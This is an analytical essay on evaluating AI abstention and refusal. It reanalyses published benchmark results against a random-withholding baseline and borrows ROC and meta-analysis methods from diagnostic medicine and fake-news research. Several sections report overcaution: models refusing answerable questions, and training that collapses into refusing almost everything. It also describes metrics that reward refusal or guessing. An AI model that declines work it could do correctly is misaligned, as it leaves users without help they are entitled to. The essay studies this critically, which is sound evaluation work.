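A *risk-coverage curve* shows how well a model could do at every answer rate. The analyst ranks the model's answers by confidence and calculates the risk for the most confident 10%, then the most confident 20%, and so on. If the confidence scores are useful, risk falls as the model answers less, whereas withholding answers at random gives a flat line. The curve also improves when the model's answers are more accurate, while d′ would measure only how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

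Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, show why one score is not enough. One hypothetical model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first answers only 0.05% of all questions wrongly, against 8% for the second, but it answers only about 5% correctly, against 72%. Neither error rates nor correct-answer rates show which model is better at deciding when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it gave only its most confident answers.

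### TruthfulQA and Claude 2.1

TruthfulQA, the 2021 benchmark of common misconceptions, scores informativeness separately because an empty answer counts as truthful. The best GPT-3 model tested on it gave truthful answers 58% of the time, but answers that were both truthful and informative only 21% of the time. So 37% of its answers were truthful but uninformative, and 42% contained a falsehood. If we treat the truthful but uninformative answers as abstentions, the model was accurate on only about 33% of the questions it answered.

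Suppose a developer halved that model's falsehoods by replacing answers with "No comment". Truthfulness would rise from 58% to 79% however the developer chose which answers to replace. If the developer replaced only false ones, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative would stay at 21%. If the developer replaced informative answers at random, that share would fall to about 10%.

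The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA has no informativeness score, so the answer rate has to take its place. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) used this version to test a prompting method on 11 models. Each model listed the facts it needed, rated its confidence in each, and answered only if its average confidence reached a threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, the average share of wrong answers fell from 13.1% to 8.9%, and the answer rate fell from 100% to 87.6%.

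Random withholding would have reduced wrong answers to 11.5%, so answering less often doesn't explain about 2.6 points of the 4.2-point reduction. But the share of correct answers also fell, from 86.9% to 78.7%. The method withheld roughly two correct answers for each wrong one, which is worthwhile only where a wrong answer does at least twice as much harm as a correct one does good. Şenol recommends it for settings such as medicine, where a human can review the question when the model abstains.

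An early commercial claim is harder to check. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 2.1* (2023) reported that the model made half as many false statements as Claude 2.0 and was much more likely to decline to answer than to give incorrect information. The test had 150 difficult factual questions, such as naming Bolivia's fifth most populous city, and graders distinguished wrong answers from admissions of uncertainty.

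If Claude 2.1 had withheld half of its predecessor's answers at random, both false statements and correct answers would have halved. The share of correct answers would therefore show how much of the improvement came from selectively withholding wrong answers. Anthropic's *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix* shows the results in a chart but gives no figures for the correct, wrong and unsure shares. It states that Claude 2.1 was not a new base model, so a large increase in knowledge is an unlikely explanation. Most of the change probably came from the model declining to answer more often, though it may have been somewhat selective about which answers it withheld.

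### OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. A language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) explains that an error counts even when it is hedged, so a reply that names the right footballer but adds that another may have scored too is graded incorrect. OpenAI estimates that about 3% of the questions are faulty.

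OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses the benchmark to compare two models that are now well out of date. All three shares are available, so an outsider can add the random-withholding baseline.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| o4-mini, withholding at random | 11.6% | 36.4% | 52% | 24% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |

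Ranking the models by correct answers would put o4-mini slightly ahead, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers as the other model. Counting only wrong answers would favour a model that simply answers less often. Withholding o4-mini's answers at random would have cut its wrong-answer rate by nearly 39 points, about four-fifths of the 49-point difference between the models.

The correct answers are the better evidence that gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained selectively. If o4-mini had withheld answers at random until it abstained as often as gpt-5-thinking-mini, it would have lost more than half of its correct answers. But gpt-5-thinking-mini's share of correct answers was only 2 percentage points lower than o4-mini's, and its accuracy when answering was nearly twice as high.

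This still does not prove that the newer model is better at distinguishing its correct answers from its wrong ones. o4-mini's confidence scores may also have separated the two well, even though it gave the wrong answers anyway. To match gpt-5-thinking-mini, it would have had to withhold 49 of every 75 wrong answers while losing only 2 of every 24 correct ones. If the scores for correct and wrong answers were normally distributed with equal variance, that would require an area under the ROC curve of about 0.90. That is high, but nobody can rule it out without o4-mini's risk-coverage curve.

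OpenAI's work on SimpleQA includes two ways to get the missing curve. One is to ask the model for its best guess and a percentage confidence. The models OpenAI tested in 2024 consistently overstated their confidence, but this matters little here because the curve depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. The other is to ask each question 100 times and use the frequency of an answer as the confidence. For o1-preview, that frequency roughly matched the chance of being right. Using either method on o4-mini would show how much of the newer model's advantage a higher threshold could have produced.

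### Scoring rules that count wrong answers

OpenAI's explanation of why models hallucinate comes from a paper by Adam Kalai and colleagues. During its initial training, a model learns to predict text. It can learn spelling this way because spelling follows regular patterns, but it can't learn to predict facts that are effectively random, such as a stranger's birthday. Errors about such facts are therefore expected, but models could still abstain from answering.

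Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage models from admitting ignorance. A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, while one that admits it doesn't know scores nothing. They propose penalising confident errors more than abstentions in the widely used benchmarks, instead of adding a few special tests of uncertainty.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and an abstention earns 0. If the chance of being right is q, answering has an expected score of q − λ(1 − q), which is positive when

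q > λ/(1 + λ)

With no penalty for wrong answers, a model should always guess. With a penalty of 1, it should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 9, only when it is more than 90% sure. The penalty determines the best threshold for answering, just as the relative severity of errors does for refusals.

The company Artificial Analysis uses a penalty of 1 in its benchmark of 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define its main score, the Omniscience Index, as

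100 × (correct − wrong)/all questions

The index runs from −100 to 100, and the prompt tells models to answer only if they are confident. A model that always abstained would score 0, enough to place fourth among the 36 models tested for the November 2025 launch. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, and only two other models scored above zero. Every model named in those results is now more than a year old, so the scores illustrate how the index works rather than how current models perform.

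Random withholding moves any score on this index towards zero, so it improves every negative score. Applying the formula to the SimpleQA figures gives −51 for o4-mini and −4 for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Withholding answers at random would have raised o4-mini to about −25, more than halfway to gpt-5-thinking-mini's score. A rise from a very negative score to a slightly negative one is therefore weak evidence of better judgement, but random withholding can't raise a negative score above zero.

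Jackson and colleagues also report a *hallucination rate*, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get fully right. This rate depends even more on the threshold. The next table is calculated from their published rates for two models and leaves out partly correct answers.

| | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | 44% |
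| GPT-5 (high), withholding at random | 17% | 21% | 25% | 44% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | 42% |

Haiku's hallucination rate is less than a third of GPT-5's, but GPT-5 could have matched it by discarding more than half of its answers at random. The low rate is therefore not evidence that Haiku is good at recognising the limits of its knowledge, though it may still be, since it is a smaller model and probably knows less.

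Other benchmarks give partial credit for abstaining. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asks for three facts in each question and gives a model one point for each correct fact, or one point for abstaining. A program that always abstained would get a third of the points, before any adjustment for difficulty. Any model that averaged less than one point per attempted question could raise its total by abstaining at random.

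### Abstention training at the same answer rate

Developers can train a model to abstain, or leave the model unchanged and withhold its least confident answers. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches at equal answer rates, using three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. They measured confidence in several ways, including a probe and *semantic entropy*, which measures how much the meaning varies across several sampled answers to the same question.

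They tested three training methods. R-Tuning teaches a model to say "I don't know" to questions it previously got wrong. TruthRL uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training reinforces those that earn more reward. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error −1. UCPO is similar but changes the credit for abstaining as training proceeds. The table gives the average risk at each trained model's own answer rate.

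| | Trained to abstain | Original model, least certain answers withheld | Trained only for accuracy, then withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |

The middle column uses semantic entropy and the last uses the probe. At the same answer rate, R-Tuning and UCPO gave a higher share of wrong answers on average than the original models, so their gains disappear in the reanalysis. TruthRL's gain remains, with a share of wrong answers about 4 points lower than the original models'.

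Zhang and colleagues then worked out where TruthRL's advantage came from. At answer rate c, the risk is

r = r₀/c − G_ans − [(1 − c)/c] × G_dis

Here r₀ is the original model's risk when it answers everything. G_ans is the number of answers that training corrected minus the number it made wrong, divided by the number of questions attempted. G_dis is the share of abstentions that were on questions the original model would have got wrong.

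In the earlier example, the original model gave 40 wrong answers in 100, and 50 answers were withheld, 35 of them wrong. So r₀ is 0.4, c is 0.5, G_dis is 0.7, and the risk is 0.8 − 0 − 0.7 = 0.1, or 10%. If training had also corrected a net 2 of the remaining 50 answers, G_ans would be 0.04 and the risk would be 6%. With random withholding, G_dis equals r₀ and the risk stays at 40%.

TruthRL's G_dis averaged 84.3%, so its abstentions were far from random, but the original models with semantic entropy averaged 84.6%. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, with an average G_ans of about 5%. Training a model only for accuracy and then withholding its least certain answers did slightly better than TruthRL, beating it in 17 of 27 comparisons when the probe measured confidence. However, the probe needs labelled answers, and semantic entropy needs repeated sampling.

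Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), who introduced the method in *TruthRL*, credit its gains to the model better recognising what it does and doesn't know. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest instead that the original model already had most of this information but did not act on it. Either way, TruthRL's gains did not require giving up correct answers. On CRAG, a test in which the model can consult retrieved documents, Wei and colleagues also report results for a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained with no credit for abstaining.

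| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 53% |
| Before training, withholding at random | 40.2% | 35.8% | 24.0% | 53% |
| Trained for accuracy only | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 60% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |

Compared with the original model, TruthRL gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, which no change of threshold could achieve. Compared with the version trained for accuracy, its rate of correct answers was about 4 points lower and its rate of wrong answers was 20 points lower.

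R-Tuning fared worse in the same study. Without retrieved documents, it reduced Qwen2.5 7B's wrong answers from 61.4% to 11.3%, averaged over four benchmarks, but correct answers also fell from 22.7% to 9.8%. The percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which Wei and colleagues call the truthfulness score, rose from −38.7 to −1.5. Withholding answers at random until the model answered as rarely as it did after R-Tuning would have raised the score to −9.7, so a threshold effect could account for nearly four-fifths of the improvement.

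### Questions that no model should be able to answer

Some benchmarks include questions whose answers are unavailable to the model, so abstaining on them is always right. These questions correspond to harmful requests, and answerable questions to benign ones. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*, built such a test from the documentation of the video game Minecraft. It has 700 answerable questions and 300 unanswerable ones about features added to the documentation after March 2025. The models could consult only older pages. One unanswerable question is about the protection offered by copper horse armour, but the pages cover only leather, iron, gold and diamond.

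A reply counts as a correct abstention only if it states that the model lacks the information. The judge records a reply claiming that copper horse armour does not exist as a *premise denial*, because the model cannot verify this. With one round of document retrieval, about 14% of replies to unanswerable questions were premise denials. Counting them as abstentions would raise some models' scores far more than others'.

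Thakur and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to abstain, including two based on Qwen2.5 3B. Trust-Align was trained to answer only from the supplied documents, and Abstain-R1 was trained to say "I don't know" and explain what information is missing. Abstain-R1 has its own prompt template, which Thakur and colleagues also tried on the original model.

| | Correct abstention | Answerable questions attempted |
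|---|---|---|
| Original model, standard prompt | 35.7% | about 98% |
| Original model, Abstain-R1's prompt | 75.7% | 75.9% |
| Abstain-R1 | 87.7% | 73.1% |
| Trust-Align | 89.3% | 43.6% |

(The figure of 98% follows from the original model's accuracy on all answerable questions and on those it attempted.)

Trust-Align raised the rate of correct abstention on unanswerable questions from 35.7% to 89.3%. Randomly withholding the original model's answers to match Trust-Align's attempt rate would have raised it to only about 71%, so the training did produce some selective abstention. But the original model would reach 86%, within the margin of error of Trust-Align's result, if it used Abstain-R1's prompt and then withheld answers at random until it attempted 43.6% of answerable questions.

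Trust-Align scored 52.2% on the answerable questions it attempted, against 50.3% for the original model, so abstaining on more than half of the answerable questions barely improved its accuracy on the rest. This is partly because the test differs from the training, as DeclineCraft also allows answers from a model's own knowledge. Thakur and colleagues say their comparison shows how the methods transfer to this setting, not how well they do what they were designed for.

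They conclude that all the models trained to abstain moved along the existing trade-off instead of improving on it. They compared these models with the best results from 40 other configurations, many of which used much larger models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, matched Abstain-R1's correct abstention rate while attempting more answerable questions.

Abstain-R1 looks better when compared with the original 3B model. The prompt accounts for 40 points of its 52-point gain in correct abstention. Training added the other 12 and reduced attempts by less than 3 points, a drop that could be due to chance. About 9 of those 12 points remain after adjusting for the lower attempt rate with the equal-variance formula. Abstain-R1 therefore seems to discriminate better than its original model, though it does not beat the best models.

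Giving models relevant documents produced a clearer improvement. Across the 40 configurations, one round of retrieval raised average correct abstention from 17.1% to 56.4% and attempts at answerable questions from 90.6% to 97.3%. Both rates rose in 33 configurations. Letting models request more documents then reduced average correct abstention to 46.4%, with almost no gain in accuracy.

Training can also teach a model to abstain selectively when the missing evidence is specific enough. Some systems save memory by deleting parts of the text a model has read, which can remove the words it needs. Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Compression-Aware Abstention*, trained a small add-on to abstain when this happened. On 463 test questions, confident wrong answers to questions that had lost their evidence fell from 232 to 7. When the evidence remained, the trained model answered correctly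 at least as often as the original in all eight conditions tested.

Prompting the original model to abstain if it lacked evidence was much less selective. When the system kept 80% of the text, the prompted model declined about half of the questions it could still answer. A version of the add-on trained on several deletion methods declined 6–10%.

The overall score in this study would have been misleading, though. A rule that abstained whenever the system kept less than 80% of the text, without looking at the text, was right 93% of the time, compared with 84–86% for the trained models. The rule did well because most questions had lost their evidence at low retention and kept it at high retention. When the system kept half of the text and the two outcomes were about equally common, the trained model scored 69% and the rule 54%, though that comparison covers only 48 questions.

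### Why rewards for abstaining can silence a model

A reward of 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining should teach a model to answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows how this reward can instead teach a model to abstain on almost every question.

Let p be the probability that a model attempts a question and q the probability that its answer would be correct. Training adjusts an internal score that determines p, and the strength of each adjustment is proportional to

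p(1 − p) × [q − λ(1 − q)]

If most training questions are too hard, the term in square brackets is negative on average, and training makes the model less likely to answer. The model uses many of the same parameters for every question, so it also becomes less likely to answer questions it would get right. Rewards for those questions should correct this, but the model has to give an answer to be rewarded for it. As p falls from 50% to 0.01%, the factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 to about 0.0001, and the correction almost disappears.

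Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the original model. Che and colleagues prove that the standard penalty contains the same factor, so it weakens just when the developer needs it. The average reward rises from a negative value towards zero, and the training chart appears to show steady improvement. Random withholding produces the same misleading gain on the Omniscience Index.

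The researchers trained Qwen2.5 1.5B in this way and tested it on 500 easy questions. Within ten training steps, the median probability of attempting a question fell from 100% to less than 1%. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so it was declining questions it could usually answer correctly. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 100%. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability also collapsed within ten steps, but it recovered after more than 6,000.

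Collapse requires training questions on which a model that always answers would lose points. Che and colleagues built their training sets to meet that condition, and they suggest that TruthRL may have avoided collapse because its training data did not meet it. They also forced the model to choose between answering and refusing with its first word. Nobody has tested whether collapse happens in the same way when a model can refuse in its own words.

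Even without a complete collapse, rewards give developers poor control over the threshold. When Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, its answer rate varied by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings, and a higher reward did not always make the model abstain more.

As a remedy, Che and colleagues propose making the model answer every question and report its confidence during training, then withholding low-confidence answers only in use. They reward both correct answers and accurate confidence reports. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised the answer rate from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. Having a confidence score for every answer also lets auditors plot a full risk-coverage curve instead of a single operating point.

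### Abstention produced by the prompt

An instruction can change the answer rate as much as training can. Thakur and colleagues tried a prompt from another benchmark that told models to answer only from the supplied text. The models then declined 93–99% of unanswerable questions, but also 33–78% of answerable ones, compared with 5–19% of answerable ones under the standard DeclineCraft prompt. Some of the extra refusals were correct under the stricter instruction, because the single passage supplied often did not contain the answer.

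The list of permitted answers can have a similar effect. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models logic problems whose correct answer was always "true" or "false". When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and the share of correct answers fell by 19.8 points. Offering an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" as the third option had nearly the same effect, and one model's output described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, an extra option made little difference.

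Ling and colleagues then removed the option to abstain and repeated the questions on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66% right, which the researchers take as evidence that the models could have answered all along. But guessing alone would give 50%, so if the models either knew an answer or guessed, they knew only about a third of the answers.

The abstentions were also more selective than the researchers' account implies. Without the extra option, the models were right on about 79% of all the questions. With it, they were right on about 91% of those they answered. If they had abstained at random, that figure would have stayed at about 79%. So the extra option made the models abstain at a lower level of doubt, but they still tended to abstain on the harder questions. If a developer added an "Unknown" option between two releases, accuracy on answered questions could rise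 by 12 points with no change to the model.

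## Pooling studies whose thresholds differ

An analyst will want to combine results from papers that test the same safety method, but the papers rarely measure at the same threshold. Medical researchers have dealt with this problem since they began pooling studies of diagnostic tests in the late 1980s. A test's hit rate (sensitivity) is the share of sick patients who test positive, and its false positive rate (100% minus specificity) is the share of healthy patients who do. If one hospital calls a result positive above 3 units and another above 5, both rates will differ between the hospitals even if the test works equally well in each.

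Suppose three studies of one test report hit rates of 56%, 80% and 95%, with false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 20%. All three have a d′ of 2.49. The average hit rate is 77%, but it would have been higher if more of the studies had used a low cut-off. The average false positive rate is 8.7%, and at that rate the test would detect 87% of cases, not 77%. The averaged point falls below the ROC curve because the curve bends, so a new test with identical discrimination could look 10 points better than the old one.

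Leeflang, Deeks and colleagues (2013), in *Cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews*, consider a single summary pair of rates inappropriate when cut-offs vary and recommend estimating the whole curve instead.

### What a correlation between the two rates means

If studies differ mainly in their cut-offs, those with higher hit rates should also have higher false positive rates. Zamora, Abraira and colleagues (2006), in *Meta-DiSc*, recommend checking for this with a rank correlation. Their example is an ultrasound test for womb cancer that measures the thickness of the womb's lining. The studies used different cut-offs for a positive result, including 3, 4 and 5 mm, and the correlation between the two rates was 0.39 (p = 0.006). Among the 21 studies that used 5 mm, they found no further sign of a threshold effect. They still recommend checking studies that share a cut-off, because readers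 of the same scan can differ in how readily they call it abnormal.

The correlation can also have causes unrelated to thresholds. Zamora and colleagues list differences in patients and setting, as well as partial verification, in which only some patients get the definitive examination. If doctors mostly send patients with positive results for that examination, many missed cases and many correct negatives never enter the data. The hit rate and the false positive rate then both look too high, especially in the studies that verified the fewest negatives. *Meta-analysis of diagnostic accuracy studies in mental health* also warns that the choice of patients can produce differences that resemble a change of threshold.

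### Summary curves and hierarchical models

The first widely used method for fitting a summary curve came from Moses, Littenberg and colleagues. It uses the logit of each rate, ln[p/(1 − p)], which plays much the same role as the z-score. For each study, the analyst calculates

D = logit(H) − logit(FA)

S = logit(H) + logit(FA)

and fits the line

D = α + βS

D measures discrimination and is the logarithm of the *diagnostic odds ratio*, the odds of a positive result in sick patients divided by the odds in healthy ones. S rises as the threshold falls. Models A and B from the earlier sections both have a ratio of 76 and a D of 4.33, but S is −1.56 for A and 1.56 for B. Model C has a ratio of 361. The intercept α is the value of D where S is zero, and β shows whether discrimination changes with the threshold. If β is 0, the odds ratio is the same along the whole curve.

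The method is easy to use, but it attributes all variation between studies to thresholds and sampling error. *Performance of methods for meta-analysis of diagnostic test accuracy with few studies* (Takwoingi, Guo and colleagues, 2015) notes that the method's standard errors are also inaccurate, which makes formal tests invalid. Two models, both more complex, have largely replaced it.

The *bivariate model* has two levels. Within a study, the number of positive results among n₁ sick and n₀ healthy patients varies by chance:

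true positives ~ Binomial(n₁, H)

false positives ~ Binomial(n₀, FA)

Between studies, logit(H) and logit(FA) follow a joint normal distribution with five parameters. The means μ₁ and μ₀ give the average operating point, the standard deviations τ₁ and τ₀ measure how much each logit varies between studies beyond sampling error, and ρ is the correlation between the two logits. A strongly positive ρ suggests a threshold effect. Many papers use specificity instead of the false positive rate, which reverses the sign of ρ.

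The *hierarchical model* of Rutter and Gatsonis gives each study i its own threshold and its own accuracy:

logit(πᵢ) = (θᵢ + αᵢx)·exp(−βx)

Here π is the share of patients who test positive, and x is 0.5 for sick patients and −0.5 for healthy ones. θᵢ measures how readily results are called positive in study i, so it rises as the cut-off falls, and αᵢ measures accuracy. Both vary between studies, around averages Θ and Λ with variances σ²_θ and σ²_α. The fifth parameter, β, allows the curve to be asymmetric. When β is 0, αᵢ equals D and θᵢ equals S/2, so A and B would have the same accuracy and θ values of −0.78 and 0.78.

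The two models are mathematically equivalent unless the analyst adds study characteristics to them, but the bivariate model naturally gives an average point, while the hierarchical model gives a curve. An analyst can also draw a curve from the bivariate model in several reasonable ways. *Multivariate random effects meta-analysis of diagnostic tests with multiple thresholds* lists five and warns that the resulting curves can differ greatly.

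Estimating five parameters also requires a fair number of studies. Takwoingi and colleagues tried to fit the bivariate model to seven studies of CT scans for appendicitis, with a total of 1,060 patients, but it failed to converge. The hierarchical model ran only with added constraints, and it implied a correlation of exactly 1 between sensitivity and specificity, although the data were compatible with no correlation. They recommend simpler models in such cases, for example pooling each rate separately.

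### Electrocardiograms read by AI

A meta-analysis from September 2026 shows how much can depend on a single study. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases* (Barboza, Ramirez-Teran and colleagues, 2026) pooled five studies of AI systems for detecting a weakly pumping heart, covering 101,875 electrocardiograms. Average sensitivity was 86% and average specificity was 79%. The logits of sensitivity and specificity had a correlation of −0.86, which the researchers read as a strong threshold effect, with the five systems at different points on roughly the same curve.

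The fifth study had only six patients with the condition. A check is possible using the published counts from the other four studies, by Carter, König, Lee and Thambiraj and their colleagues.

| | Hit rate | False positive rate | Diagnostic odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter | 84.5% | 16.4% | 28 |
| König | 82.3% | 22.8% | 16 |
| Lee | 85.4% | 19.2% | 25 |
| Thambiraj | 92.4% | 35.5% | 22 |

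Thambiraj's system fits the threshold explanation, since it has the highest detection and false positive rates. A different threshold can't explain König's results, because that system detected slightly fewer cases than Carter's and also produced more false positives. With Carter's odds ratio, König's system would have detected 89% of cases at its actual false positive rate. The difference is too large to be chance, though it may come from the patients rather than the software.

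The unweighted correlation between the logits of the two rates in the table is 0.85. Without Thambiraj's study it is −0.70, whereas a threshold effect would make it positive. Barboza and colleagues rated that study at high risk of bias and removed it in a sensitivity analysis, which left too few studies to estimate the correlation again. The evidence that thresholds explain most of the variation therefore depends on one system with an unusually low cut-off.

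Across 12 pooled studies of several heart and lung conditions, the correlation was close to zero (0.08). The studies' thresholds still varied, but differences between the diseases were large enough to hide the effect of that variation.

### Games that teach people to spot fake news

The closest precedent for auditing published safety gains is the reanalysis of the Bad News game. In this game, developed by Roozenbeek and van der Linden, players spend about 15 minutes as producers of fake news and learn six manipulation techniques. The World Health Organization and the UK Cabinet Office supported Go Viral!, a shorter game about COVID-19 misinformation. In most evaluations, people rated the reliability of headlines on a seven-point scale before and after playing. Ratings of fake headlines fell, and the researchers concluded that the games worked.

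One of these papers collected ratings of true headlines but did not report them, and another left them out of its main analysis. A safety benchmark without benign requests has the same gap. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, obtained the raw data from five papers and analysed ratings of both true and fake headlines. They had eight sets of results from people who played one of the games and five from control groups. Four of the control groups played Tetris, and the fifth only answered demographic questions. Their total of 17,867 participants includes one group of 480 twice, and 13,564 came from a single study.

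Treating each point on the rating scale as a cut-off gave several operating points per person, enough to calculate an ROC area. A second index measured the general tendency to call headlines false. The next table shows the average change after playing, in standard deviations (Cohen's d, which is unrelated to d′).

| | Fake-news games | Controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 (p = 0.61) |
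| Tendency to answer "false" | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.41 (p = 0.01) |

The games made people more suspicious of all news, with no detectable gain in discrimination over the controls. However, the published test statistic implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4 for the difference in discrimination. A modest benefit is therefore possible, and the paper's title is stronger than its pooled result supports. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham also joined the ROC points with straight lines, which Levi and colleagues found can make threshold changes look like small differences in discrimination.

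The largest study showed better discrimination (d = 0.17), but its two true headlines were about President Trump wanting a border wall and Britain leaving the European Union. Players already rated these 6.1 out of 7 on average, and a game was unlikely to make them doubt such familiar news. Familiar headlines can't reveal extra caution, just as requests for bread recipes can't in a refusal test. A later study used true headlines as obscure as the fake ones, such as one about Super Bowl television ratings. Among its 96 players, the ROC area barely changed (0.73 to 0.75, p = 0.36), while the tendency to answer "false" rose by 0.47 standard deviations.

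The data cannot show why people became more suspicious, because two explanations would produce the same ratings. People may have demanded more evidence before calling a headline true, or the game may have made every headline look less convincing. The same ambiguity arises when a language model starts refusing more of everything, but discrimination has not improved in either case.

*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports coordinated replications by four student teams at the University of Victoria in Canada, with 353 participants in total. Each team used 24 false and 8 true tweets, wrote its own instructions and compared Bad News with Tetris. Every team reproduced the original finding that belief in false tweets fell. But belief in true tweets fell almost as much (d = 0.51, against 0.58 for false ones), even for those that participants had correctly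 believed at first. The area under the ROC curve did not change, and a Bayesian test favoured no effect on discrimination by about eight to one. The researchers estimated, though, that their main test had only about a 50% chance of detecting an effect if the game reduced belief in false tweets alone.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found the opposite when they reanalysed a study of 1,002 people in India, where discrimination had improved by 0.45 standard deviations. The study had no control group, and everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so the second set may have been easier.

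*Re-examining the bad news game* (2025) reports a preregistered follow-up in which Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and a colleague gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants and varied which set came first. Neither discrimination (d = 0.04) nor the tendency to answer "false" (d = 0.10) changed significantly. The gain in the earlier Indian study remains unexplained. Easier headlines do not seem to account for it, because the 74 people who saw the sets in the original order did not improve either.

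In a 2021 paper on Go Viral!, the games' creators and their co-authors argued that the fall in belief in true news was small and variable, and might come from the particular headlines rather than general scepticism. In one of their Bad News experiments, which used equal numbers of true and false headlines, the game raised ratings of the true ones. They later added exercises after the game that gave players feedback on their judgements. In their experiment with 2,558 people, discrimination improved slightly with the exercises (d = 0.06). The game alone did not improve discrimination (d = −0.05) and made people more suspicious, so this experiment supports the criticism of the original game.

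In another of their studies, the average ROC area among 516 Swedish school students rose from 0.87 to 0.91 after they played Bad News. *Re-examining the bad news game* calls this effect negligible because it lists d as 0.06. That figure is probably a mistake, because the effect was significant at p < 0.001, and an effect that small normally would not be with 516 people. A similar rise in the largest study had a d of 0.17. The improvement was probably larger than the follow-up suggests, although the study had no control group and so does not prove that the game caused it.

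Research on police lineups went through a similar dispute. In a sequential lineup, the witness sees one person at a time instead of the whole group. A 2011 meta-analysis by Steblay and colleagues favoured this method because, although it reduced both correct and mistaken identifications, it raised the ratio of correct to mistaken ones. Rotello and Chen criticise this ratio, which also rises when witnesses become more cautious. When Mickes and colleagues compared ROC curves in 2012, they found that showing everyone at once was better. According to Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, that result greatly changed how police use lineups.

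### Pooling papers on language models

An analyst could pool papers on a safety method in the same way, provided each paper tests the model with and without the method on the same prompts and with the same judge. For each paper, the analyst calculates two changes from the base model:

h = z(H with the method) − z(H of the base model)

f = z(FA with the method) − z(FA of the base model)

The change in d′ is h − f, and the change in c is −(h + f)/2. Comparing each method with its own base model removes many differences between papers, because a strict judge or unusually alarming benign prompts will affect the base model's rates too. The comparison does not remove these differences completely, because a method may work better on some prompts than on others.

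The next table applies this to three invented studies, each with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign prompts. The last column shows the gain in hit rate that remains at the new false refusal rate, calculated with the equal-variance formula.

| Invented study | Hit rate | False refusal rate | h | f | Change in d′ | Gain remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% → 85% | 4% → 10% | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.04 ± 0.22 | 1 point |
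| 2 | 60% → 80% | 2% → 2% | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.59 ± 0.28 | 20 points |
| 3 | 80% → 95% | 5% → 25% | 0.80 | 0.97 | −0.17 ± 0.22 | −1.5 points |

Only study 2 shows better discrimination, although averaging the hit rates would give a gain of 17 points and make the three studies look consistent. The results for d′ differ by far more than chance would allow, so a pooled estimate should let the true effect vary between studies. A standard random-effects calculation gives an average improvement in d′ of 0.15 ± 0.41, and even that margin is probably too narrow with only three studies. The disagreement between the studies is more useful than the average, and the analyst should look for what study 2 did differently.

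With many more papers, the analyst could fit the bivariate model to the pairs of h and f, adding the sampling error of each. On a plot of h against f, pure threshold effects lie on a straight line through the origin with slope s, and real improvements lie above it. Here s is the base model's ROC slope, which is set to 1 in the table. If s were 0.6, 6 points of study 1's gain and nearly 3 points of study 3's would remain, so these two apparent threshold effects would become partial improvements.

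The slope s has to come from running the base model at several thresholds. Estimating it from the published methods would be circular, because methods that refuse more might also discriminate better. A positive correlation between h and f would not rule this out, since more of the same training, for example, could raise both the refusal rate and discrimination.

Papers that share one set of base-model results are not independent, because an error in the base rates shifts h or f in all of them. An analyst who treated them as independent would overstate the precision of the average. There may be few papers to pool, since hardly any of the papers Wan and colleagues reviewed evaluated utility.

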